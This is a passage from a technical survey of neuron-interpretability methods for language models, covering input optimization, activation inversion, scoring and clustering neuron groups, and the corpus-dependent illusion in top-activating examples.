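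### Do the channels match the neuron's behaviour?

For the main test, a language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and a few texts that matched it strongly. A language model then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 unrelated ones. The description counted as faithful if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the first set (p < 0.05). For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 15 SAE features that aligned best with the neuron's weights and tested two kinds of description for them. These are the shares of descriptions that passed:

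| Model and layer | ROTATE | SAE features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE does better than the SAE features in every layer, but in Gemma more than half of its channels fail. The test is also lenient, because the sentences only have to activate the neuron more than unrelated ones do. Even the random baseline passes about a fifth of the time.

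Plain projection did much worse. For 20 Gemma neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues took successive groups of 50 tokens from the top of the ordinary ranking and treated each group as a channel. Only 10 per cent of these channels passed. That figure includes groups from further down the ranking, so it may understate how useful the first 50 tokens are.

Another test assigned each of the neuron's 1,000 strongest texts to the channel that matched it best, then measured the neuron's activation after one channel was removed from w_gate. Removing a text's assigned channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. Some of this difference follows from how the texts were assigned, because the best-matching channel naturally contributes a lot, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that removing the others will have so little effect.

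Avrahamy and colleagues then merged the channel descriptions into one description of up to 50 words for each of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model was given a text that activated the neuron and chose between this description and a rival one based on top-activating examples. Overall, ROTATE's descriptions were chosen two to three times as often as the rival ones. They were preferred to the descriptions by Choi and colleagues in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons on texts ranked between 100 and 500. The other rival descriptions, which combined top examples with the plain ranking of tokens, nearly tied with ROTATE's on the 100 texts from the Pile that activated the neuron most strongly.

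The advantage on moderate activations makes sense, because top examples contain little information about them. But the comparison favours long lists of themes, because the judge was told to let a description win if any one of its themes explained the text, and not to penalize the others. ROTATE's description of one neuron in layer 12 covers the word "the", workplace interactions, philosophy, logins, compass directions and several other themes. Such a description can have high coverage even if the neuron does not fire on most of the texts that seem to fit it. To measure its reliability, the judge would also need to see texts on which the neuron does not fire.

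ROTATE finds its channels without running the model, but describing and testing them still took 2 million tokens from the Pile. The method is also limited to what single tokens can express, so it cannot find neurons that respond to position, and a channel for "security" does not show whether "social" has to come before it.

### Writing an input from scratch

Researchers who study image networks often use gradient ascent to find what activates a neuron. They start from random noise and repeatedly make small changes to the pixels that raise the neuron's activation. This method is hard to apply to text because tokens are discrete, so "horse" can't be changed gradually into "motorbike".

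Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, got round this by giving each position in a five-word input a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. The network receives the weighted average of the word embeddings, which can change gradually. The best average might blend hundreds of words, however, and no real text does that. They therefore used the Gumbel softmax:

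p = softmax((log q + g) / τ)

Here q is the current set of weights, which add up to 1, and g is random noise that makes the procedure try different words. The temperature τ falls slowly during the search, so that by the end nearly all the weight at each position is on one word. For example, without the noise, two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at τ = 1 would have weights of about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1.

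They applied this to Imaginet, a small recurrent network trained on 566,435 photo captions. One part predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the photo. In both parts, the optimized 5-grams activated the chosen units more strongly than the best 5-grams from a corpus, and the difference was highly significant.

The "race" unit is the network's output score for "race" as the next word, not an MLP neuron. Its best corpus 5-gram was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimized 5-gram, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32. The spelling mistakes come from the captions. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing, and that corpus search revealed only the latter.

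That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on comparing one corpus 5-gram with one optimized 5-gram. A list of the 20 best captions might well have included a motorbike. The optimized 5-gram also mixes both subjects, so it doesn't show how strongly the unit responds to motorbikes alone. Running the network on a few motorbike captions would show that.

Optimized inputs have a clearer advantage over a corpus for function words such as "a" and "and". Nearly all captions contain function words, so a corpus search can't easily show whether a visual unit needs them. The optimized inputs for visual units rarely include any. For one such unit, the best corpus 5-gram was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44, and the optimized one was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.46. Function words do seem to matter in the part of the model that predicts the next word,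 where the optimized input for "umbrella" still ends in "under an".

### Do neurons want something that isn't a word?

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) optimizes an input vector by adjusting weights over the vocabulary. The weights can take any value, including negative ones, so the result can be a vector that no text produces. The study covers 924 of BERT's layer outputs ("neurons" in the broader sense), with inputs one word long. The average activation was 42.5 on the optimized vector and 1.28 on the best real word, about 3 per cent as much.

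Baeumel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that single units do not encode words. The optimized vectors also had an average cosine similarity of only 0.124 to the closest word, which seems to support their conclusion. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

However, we should expect a large gap even for a linear unit. Suppose a unit computes w·x, and BERT's 30,522 word vectors have equal lengths and point in random directions in 768 dimensions. The best input of that length points along w. The closest word vector would have a cosine similarity to w of only about 0.14, so it would reach about 14 per cent of the maximum. Real word vectors are not random, but this shows that geometry alone can produce low scores. In BERT, gradient ascent can also exploit up to 12 layers of nonlinear computation, which could easily widen the gap.

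Such vectors also never appeared in training, so training did not shape the model's response to them. Optimizing an image's pixels without constraints has the same problem and often produces patterns that look like noise. Baeumel and colleagues accept that their vectors may be artefacts of this kind. They also optimized the average activation of 250 units that respond strongly to a given word, and in their better setting the resulting vector was closest to that word 67 per cent of the time. The search can therefore arrive near real words when enough units constrain it.

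We can therefore infer little from the 3 per cent figure about what triggers a unit in text. We can't even use it to estimate how much less the best word activates the unit than the best sentence does, because the study did not test longer inputs.

### Generating fluent text

Later methods work with real tokens throughout. GCG, first developed to find prompts that break a chatbot's safety training, uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and keeps the ones that work best. EPO adds a preference for fluent text. Both run a separate search for each neuron or direction.

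De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, instead trained a language model to write such texts on request. It is a modified copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model under study. It receives a direction v and writes a short text x, and its reward is

s(v, x) = highest value of cos(v, h_t) over the positions t in x

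where h_t is the original model's residual stream at position t, in layer 42. Training began with pairs of directions and matching texts from a corpus and continued with reinforcement learning on this reward. The method therefore needs a corpus for training but not for each query. Writing 64 texts takes far less computing time than one search with GCG (82 times as much) or EPO (280 times).

One test targeted the residual stream at the last token of a real passage, minus an average activation. A single generated text reached a cosine similarity of 0.80 with this target, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in a 10-million-token corpus reached 0.60. In a similar test, each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025 to the best similarity. At that rate, matching a single generated text would take roughly eight doublings, or 2.5 billion tokens. The generated texts were also natural,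 in that another language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the original passages.

A more direct test used small add-ons to the model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had trained each add-on to fire on one known trigger, and its input vector works much like a neuron's w. When the trigger was a word such as "Norway" or "violin", 69 per cent of the generated texts contained it, compared with 49 per cent of the texts from corpus search. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the generated texts contained it, compared with 5 per cent of those from the corpus. These figures use whichever sign of the vector worked better. A researcher who did not know the trigger would have to try both signs, and only 35 per cent of the texts generated that way contain the word.

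For 89 per cent of SAE features, at least one of eight generated texts activated the feature, and for 30 per cent the activation exceeded the highest in the corpus. But 6.5 per cent of the features never fired on any generated text. Descriptions based on the generated texts were worse than those based on corpus passages. One likely reason is that the generated texts are less varied, which makes it harder to work out what the contexts that activate a feature have in common.

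The reward also differs from a neuron's activation. Cosine similarity is highest when the residual stream contains v and little else, whereas a ReLU neuron activates strongly whenever the dot product w·x is large. Neurons in Llama and Qwen are gated and multiply two dot products, so we would need to use the activation itself as the reward for them.

### Texts that give the same activation

Finding texts that reproduce an activation is a different task from finding the maximum. In *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), the starting point is a text x_q and the activation vector z_q it produces at some place in the model. The aim is to find the other texts that give nearly the same vector:

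B = all texts x for which D(f(x), z_q) ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the vector that x produces at that place, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If all these texts have "John" as the subject but differ in everything else, the vector probably encodes that the subject is John and little more. The properties that vary show what information the model has dropped at this point.

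There are too many possible texts to check every one, so Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to reconstruct a text from its activation vector. To query it, they add noise to the vector and sample many texts, then run the original model on each and keep those whose activations fall within the threshold. This check removes wrong answers, but the generator may still miss some kinds of text. In one case study, they enumerated inputs to test for such gaps.

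One of their models counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. For an input with three occurrences of "g", they looked at the vector at the "g" after the bar. Before the first MLP layer, all texts with similar vectors also had "g" in that place, but some had four occurrences instead of three. After the MLP layer, only texts with three remained, so the layer made the count more distinct. At the colon in the next layer, the similar texts still had a count of three, but the letter could now be "c" or "m", so the model had kept the count and mostly dropped the letter.

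A search for the maximum would not reveal that the model mixes up three and four before the MLP layer and separates them afterwards. If some direction grew with the count, the top examples would be texts with nine occurrences, the most in the data. They would show only that the direction has to do with counting.

The same search could also be useful for a single neuron. Given a target activation of, say, 0.7, it would return texts that activate the neuron moderately, which a list of top examples leaves out. If the neuron is polysemantic, these texts might be a confusing mixture, since one number holds much less information than a vector. Published studies have mostly looked at vectors such as the outputs of attention heads.

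*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended the approach to larger models. It replaced the sharp threshold with a probability that falls smoothly with distance, and introduced a generator that wastes fewer samples. In a test on GPT-2 small with a fixed threshold, 3.5 per cent of InverseScope's generated texts were too far from the target, compared with 10.2 per cent of InversionView's. For the hardest attention head, the shares were 31.7 and 60.5 per cent respectively.

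They also quantified the inspection of samples with a feature consistency rate. The researcher defines a property, such as the language pair in a translation prompt, and the rate is the share of generated texts that match the original text on this property. In Gemma-2-2B, the attention outputs began to encode the language pair clearly at around layer 13, and the word to be translated at around layer 16.

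A consistency rate means little without the rate expected by chance. With six language pairs, random prompts would agree about a sixth of the time, but with thousands of possible words they would almost never agree. The choice of inputs also matters. Luo and colleagues trained a separate generator for each task, and one trained only on translation prompts will produce translation prompts whatever the activation encodes.

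The original *InverseScope* method worked reliably only for inputs of a few dozen tokens. The 2026 version covers models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports that the generator also works on inputs unlike its training data.

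## How is a group of neurons queried?

A search ranks texts by giving each one a score. A single neuron's activation can be used directly as the score, but a group of neurons has several activations at every token position. The researcher has to combine these into one score first, and different ways of combining them can put different texts at the top.

### Four ways to score a group

Suppose a group has m neurons, with activations a_1, …, a_m at one token position. Four possible scores are

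sum = a_1 + … + a_m

Euclidean norm = √(a_1² + … + a_m²)

minimum = the smallest of a_1, …, a_m

weighted projection = c_1·a_1 + … + c_m·a_m

where c_1, …, c_m are weights that the researcher chooses. Here are the scores for a group of three neurons on three inputs:

| Input | Activations | Sum | Norm | Minimum | Projection with weights 1, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 5.2 | 3 | 9 |
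| B | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5, 3, 0 | 8 | 5.8 | 0 | 11 |

The sum ranks the inputs in the order B, A, C, and the norm ranks them in the order B, C, A. The minimum ranks A first, and the weighted projection ranks C first.

The sum measures the group's total activity, so one very active neuron can make up for two silent ones. The norm favours inputs on which any neuron is extremely active, and it treats −10 like 10, which is useful for gated neurons if both signs matter. The minimum is high only when every neuron is active, so it helps find what the whole group has in common. A weighted projection measures how strongly an input activates the neurons in a particular pattern, which is useful only if there is a good reason for the weights.

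A poor choice of how to combine the activations can hide the pattern. In the earlier example, each of the three "social security" neurons had an activation of 1 on the phrase and 2 on its own unrelated triggers. The norm is √3, or about 1.7, for the phrase and 2 for the unrelated triggers, so the phrase ranks below them. It ranks above them when the activations are combined by sum or minimum.

All these scores require the neurons' activations to be on a common scale. If one neuron's activations reach 50 and the others' reach 0.5, ranking by the sum is practically the same as querying the first neuron alone. A common remedy is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, but this inflates the activations of neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is 0.01, so each 1 becomes 100, compared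 with only 2 for a neuron that has an activation of 1 on half of all tokens and zero elsewhere. Dividing by a high quantile of each neuron's non-zero activations avoids this problem.

Subtracting each neuron's mean doesn't affect the ranking by sum, because it changes every input's score by the same amount. It can change the ranking by norm, because a neuron with an activation of 0 and a mean of 2 would then have a value of −2, which contributes as much to the norm as a value of 2. If activations can be negative, the norm can also fall when an activation rises, so it can't be used with DeepEverest's index.

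The program should combine the neurons' activations at each position before taking the text's highest score. If it adds up the neurons' separate peaks instead, a long text can rank first even if the neurons never fire together.

### Neurons that fire together

Often nobody knows in advance which neurons belong together. One way to find out is to measure the correlation ρ between each pair of neurons' activations over many token positions, then apply hierarchical clustering. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Hierarchical clustering starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. This produces a tree, which gives the clusters when cut at a chosen distance.

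Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, applied this method to neurons that affect the prediction of rare words. They studied the last MLP layer of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's prediction error on rare English words changed, using a sample of 25,088 tokens. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 1.7 per cent of the neurons had an especially large effect. Some of these "rare token neurons" raise the predicted probability of rare words, and others lower it.

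The clustering used 1 − |ρ| as the distance between two neurons, where ρ is their correlation, and cut the tree at 0.5. Two single neurons can therefore merge only if their correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Because the distance ignores the sign of ρ, neurons whose activations move in opposite directions can end up in the same cluster. Their activations would cancel out in a plain sum, so one of them needs its sign flipped before the query.

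The published correlations make large clusters unlikely. Correlations within groups of 50 rare-token neurons averaged between 0.004 and 0.052 across five models, compared with −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the rare-token groups had slightly lower average correlations than the random group. A group with an average near zero could still contain a few closely related pairs, but the paper does not report how many clusters it found.

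Its main text gives a much more impressive figure, an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 within the groups and 0.03 among random neurons. Cosine similarity does not subtract each neuron's mean, so it can be high even when activations are uncorrelated. For example, activations of (5, 6, 5, 6) and (5, 5, 6, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a correlation of zero. Some of the 0.41 may therefore come from neurons being usually active rather than responding to the same texts.

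Two later papers reached a more cautious conclusion. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) treated the rare-token neurons as a network, with links based on mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. They then measured the network's modularity, which is high if the strong links fall mostly within separate communities. Modularity was 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random groups of the same size, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models. They concluded that the neurons are coordinated without forming distinct clusters.

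The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Modularity was higher for the rare-token neurons in all five models. If the models were independent and there were no real difference, this would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) used correlations for the links and found almost no difference, with modularity of 0.03 to 0.11 for rare-token neurons and 0.04 to 0.09 for random ones. The papers also defined rare tokens differently. Whether these neurons look clustered seems to depend heavily on how the links and rare tokens are defined.

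### Factorising the activations

Clustering puts each neuron in only one group, although a polysemantic neuron may belong in several. Matrix factorisation doesn't have this restriction. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used a version called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They put one MLP layer's activations into a matrix A with a row for each neuron and a column for each token position, and approximated it as

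A ≈ Z·Y

Z has a row for each neuron and k columns, one for each feature. Each column contains the weight of every neuron in that feature. Y has a row for each feature and a column for each token position, and its entries are the amounts of each feature at each position. The weights in Z can be negative, but the amounts in Y cannot, so the features at a position can only be added together.

Suppose three neurons form two features, one for days with weights (2, 1, 0) and one for prices with weights (0, 1, 3). These positions have the following activations:

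| Text | Amount of "day" | Amount of "price" | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on Monday" | 3 | 0 | 6, 3, 0 |
| "costs £40" | 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 6 |
| "Friday's price" | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 3 |

The middle neuron fires on all three texts, and its own list of top examples would mix days with prices. The two columns of amounts, which are the rows of Y, separate the days from the prices.

To find Z and Y, the program starts with random values and alternates between two steps. It first holds Y fixed and calculates the Z that fits A best. Then it holds Z fixed and multiplies each entry of Y by a non-negative factor chosen to improve the fit. During training it also sets all but the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each column of Z, by absolute value, to zero. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so each feature uses about 143 of them.

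To answer a reverse activation query directly from the factorisation, the researcher sorts a feature's row of Y to find the token positions where the feature contributes most, then reads the surrounding text. In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature's top positions were all in phrases with a form of "resonate". Another's were in text about introducing rules, such as police who "enacted curfews" and schools that must "implement a comprehensive framework".

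Y covers only the texts used for the factorisation. To score new text, Shafran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the feature's column of Z and the activations at each position, then took the highest value in the sentence. This score depends on the proportions of the activations, not their size. With equal weights, input A from the first table would score 1, C 0.79 and B 0.58. An input with activations of only 0.01 on all three neurons would also score 1.

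They used this score to compare SNMF with SAEs. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, described each feature from its top texts, and a model then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The result for each feature was

log(average score on fitting sentences / average score on neutral sentences)

More than 75 per cent of the SNMF features had a positive result. For Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. If these are natural logarithms, the scores on fitting sentences were typically about 20 times as high in the first layer and 1.6 times as high in the last. SNMF did about as well as large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same data.

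SNMF had a clearer advantage when Shafran and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation's fluency and how well it expressed the feature's concept, both from 0 to 2. SNMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat directions calculated from labelled examples of the concept. But the combined ratings were low, averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 in the Llama layers for which the paper gives figures, even though these averages use each feature's best result across several strengths and both signs.

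Features for related concepts share neurons. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week share a core group of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group raised the next-word scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores of the other six days. The effect was less specific for some days. For example, Saturday's own neurons also raised the score of "Sunday" slightly. Querying the core group should therefore return texts about any day, so a query for texts about Monday would also need to include Monday's own neurons.

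Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 features per layer, far fewer than the thousands in a typical SAE. It isn't clear whether SNMF would still work well with that many.

### Neurons that produce one answer

A group can also consist of the neurons that matter for a particular output, whether or not they fire on the same texts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows that such a group can be small. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb form, such as "like" or "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". For each neuron, the method multiplies the change in activation between a singular and a plural version of the sentence by the gradient of the score difference between the two verb forms. The neurons with the highest products form the circuit.

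To test a circuit, the researchers kept the real activations of some neurons and set all the others to their averages. Let m be the resulting score difference between the two verb forms, and let m_0 be its value when every neuron is at its average. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m_0) / (m of the full model − m_0)

completeness = (m with only the rest active − m_0) / (m of the full model − m_0)

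A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so it does the whole task and the other neurons can't do the task without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons came close to both values on 40 test pairs per task, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice. The model has 458,752 neurons, but the circuit sizes count the same neuron at two token positions as two. Circuits of SAE features needed about as many units. Leaving out connections as well as neurons was harder, and circuits needed about 100,000 connections to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

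Top-activating examples helped label the neurons in another task, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method traced 257 neurons. The researchers used descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which are based on such examples, to pick out 23 that looked meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

Some of the descriptions fit their groups only loosely. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". Both make sense in this question, but top examples for the two groups could include many texts unrelated to Dallas or Austin. The 23 neurons are also only 9 per cent of those traced. The groups match those reported in an earlier study of a different model, so the researchers knew what to look for. For every group except "state",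 changing the activations changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label, which is independent support for those groups.

A query for a whole circuit also needs a different score, because the neurons that recognize Dallas and those that produce "Austin" can act at different token positions. A sum at one position would miss part of the circuit, so it makes sense to find each neuron's peak activation in the text and add the peaks.

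Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the sorting. They give each neuron two profiles for every prompt, one showing how much each input token contributed to its activation and one showing how much it raised or lowered each likely next token. For two neurons, let p be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and q that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity is the harmonic mean

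2pq / (p + q)

averaged over the prompts in which both neurons appear. If two neurons have the same triggers (p = 0.9) but opposite effects (q = 0), the similarity is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45. This keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from those that suppress it.

With 64 clusters, only 10.3 per cent of pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects under k-means, a standard clustering method, and 12.4 per cent under hierarchical clustering with Ward linkage, the kind used for the rare-token neurons. But the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, where 1 means that every neuron is much closer to its own cluster than to any other and 0 means that neurons lie on the border between clusters.

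Even so, some clusters had a large and specific effect. On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Setting the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered that probability to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent.

### How much of a group comes from the method

Researchers usually choose the number of groups by hand. Arora and colleagues used 64 clusters for the capitals and 20 for another dataset. The researcher sets k in SNMF and the cutting distance in hierarchical clustering, and each determines the number of groups. There may be no single correct number. When Shafran and colleagues factorised their features again with smaller values of k, features for single days merged into broader ones, such as one for the middle of the week, and finally into a general feature for days. Each level describes something real, so reporting several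 levels is more informative than reporting only one.

The groups also depend on the corpus. Suppose two neurons each fire on half the tokens in French text, independently of each other, and never fire in other languages. If a tenth of the corpus is French, their correlation is 0.47, which could easily put them in the same cluster. If the whole corpus is French, their correlation is 0. The weekday hierarchy came from sentences about units of time, and factorising activations on computer code would probably not produce it.

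With enough neurons, some will seem to belong together by chance. A layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons and therefore about 60.6 million pairs. If the neurons were all unrelated and we measured their activations at 1,000 independent positions, we would still expect about 95,000 pairs with a correlation above 0.1 or below −0.1. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, which makes such chance correlations more common.

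Naming a group from the texts that formed it is circular. The neurons were grouped because they are active on the same texts, so those texts tend to have something in common, and a reader will usually find a name for it. Scoring the name on the same texts doesn't help much. Arora and colleagues had a language model write 20 descriptions for each of eight hand-picked groups and kept the one that best predicted the group's profiles. For the effects on the next token, the model's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a human expert's. But the model had 20 attempts per group and saw the prompts used to score its descriptions.

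A held-out check avoids this by using separate texts for each stage:

1. Remove duplicate documents and split the rest at random into three parts. Keep each document whole, because positions in the same document resemble each other.
2. On part one, choose the number of groups, each neuron's scale and weight, and the scoring rule. Don't change them afterwards.
3. On part two, find each group's highest-scoring texts and have a person or a model name the group.
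4. On part three, give a different reader the name and a mixture of texts with high, moderate and low scores, but not the scores themselves. Measure how well the reader can tell which texts score highly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 random groups of the same size, made up of neurons from the same layers that fire about as often.

The real group would do better than all 100 random groups by luck about 1 per cent of the time. The random groups matter because even an arbitrary sum of neurons has top texts, and some of those texts will suggest a usable name.

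We can check the membership of the groups separately by clustering the neurons again on part two and counting how many pairs from the same original cluster are still together. With 64 clusters of equal size, two unrelated clusterings would keep only about 1.6 per cent of these pairs together.

All three parts come from the same corpus, so the two French neurons would pass both checks. We would have to repeat the clustering on French text alone to find that they have little in common beyond the language.

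## Why do top-activating examples mislead?

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT appears to respond to questions about songs if we look only at text from Quora, where the inputs that activate it most ask what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activate it most start with a date, including one about a British pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they describe someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each list has a clear theme, but the theme depends on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is a general problem.

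### The experiment on BERT

Their four corpora contained 624,712 sentences in total:

- 164,246 questions from Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 passages from a random sample of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from novels

BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and the researchers used the marker's final vector to represent the whole sentence. This vector has 768 coordinates, which the researchers call neurons. For comparison, they also ranked the sentences by their dot products with random vectors.

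Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction, and some contained random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were strongly activating or random. A pattern had to appear in at least three of the ten sentences to count.

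| | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

Top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random sentences do. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron or direction is a meaningful unit. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

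### Why the theme changes with the corpus

Top-activating examples mislead partly because each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions of the vector space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one corpus may not resemble those in another.

Merging the corpora would often not help. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared corpora in pairs, using the ten highest activations from each. In 62 per cent of cases, all ten from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other, so a merged top-ten list would contain sentences from only one corpus. A separate list for each corpus avoids this.

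Narrow corpora explain why the patterns differ, but not why random directions have patterns at all. The paper attributes this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have vectors close together, and if two vectors are a distance d apart, their dot products with any direction of length 1 differ by at most d. So when one sentence about military history has a very high activation, similar sentences will usually have high activations too. The top-activating examples then share a theme even if the direction has nothing to do with the military.

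To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both values are so low that the difference supports the explanation only modestly.

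The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which mathematics becomes steadily more common.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A global concept has a direction that works from any starting point.

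A list of top examples looks much the same in all three cases. To distinguish between the last two, the researchers took 915 tokens that were common in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. A steady trend would occur by chance 1.7 per cent of the time, since only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups rise or fall steadily. In single corpora, it occurred for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs.

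Only 1.6 per cent of pairs rose in all four corpora or fell in all four. If the trends in different corpora were unrelated, we would expect about 0.06 per cent, so BERT does have some global directions. They often involve quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is". But a trend found in one corpus usually does not hold in all the others.

### Does this apply to MLP neurons and SAE features?

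The match between neurons and random directions may not hold for MLP neurons. The samples were also small, with five to eight neurons per corpus. The experiment could have given these results even if patterns were about 20 percentage points more or less common for neurons than for random directions.

More importantly, the BERT "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream. Its axes, unlike those of an MLP layer, are arbitrary in theory, so its coordinates should look like random directions. In Gurnee and colleagues' search for compound words, single MLP neurons did better than random combinations of neurons. No one seems to have repeated the annotation experiment on MLP neurons with random combinations as a control.

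Dependence on the corpus is a more general problem, because it comes from the texts and not from the choice of axes. It affects at least some MLP neurons. For example, 70M.L1.N111 seemed to detect a single German word stem when tested on one corpus, but it responded to many n-grams on another.

Neo and colleagues suggest that the illusion may not affect the neurons they studied, because each promotes one particular next token regardless of context. Each neuron's strongest prompts also came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Comparing each neuron's strongest prompts from each dataset separately would test this more directly.

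The closest thing to a repeat on SAE features is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which studied features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B on four corpora (the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia and computer code). One language model described each feature from examples, and another scored how well the description predicted the feature's activations. The paper measured how consistent the features' scores were across corpora, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation comes from differences between features that persist across corpora. The values ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 across four scoring methods and both models.

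Much of this instability may be noise, although it looks like the BERT illusion. Drawing new examples from the same corpus gave values between −0.08 and 0.35. The ten best-scoring features on the Pile and on general web pages overlapped less than chance would predict, although the two corpora are similar. The descriptions remained similar by automatic measures of meaning, but those measures are crude. The results show that scores from one set of examples are unreliable, but they don't show that the features change meaning between corpora.

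### Extreme inputs combine several influences

A list of top-activating examples can also mislead when the corpus is broad. A neuron's activation usually has several contributions and is highest when they all occur together, so the top examples make minor contributions look more important than they are.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every question, and quotation marks, a person's name and a mention of music each add 1. If 10 per cent of questions contain quotation marks, 20 per cent contain a name and 2 per cent mention music, all independently, then one question in 2,500 has all three. In a corpus of 100,000 questions, about 40 would have an activation of 6, enough to fill a list of the 16 top-activating examples. A reader would see only questions about named musicians and quoted songs, although 98 per cent of the questions that activate the neuron do not mention music.

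The Quora list for neuron 221 looks much like this, but nobody has measured the separate contributions. Searching a larger corpus can make the problem worse because it finds rarer combinations with even higher activations. In gated neurons, the strongest inputs may also come from a different combination of signs than the most interpretable inputs, as in neuron 31.9634.

### One trigger crowds out the others

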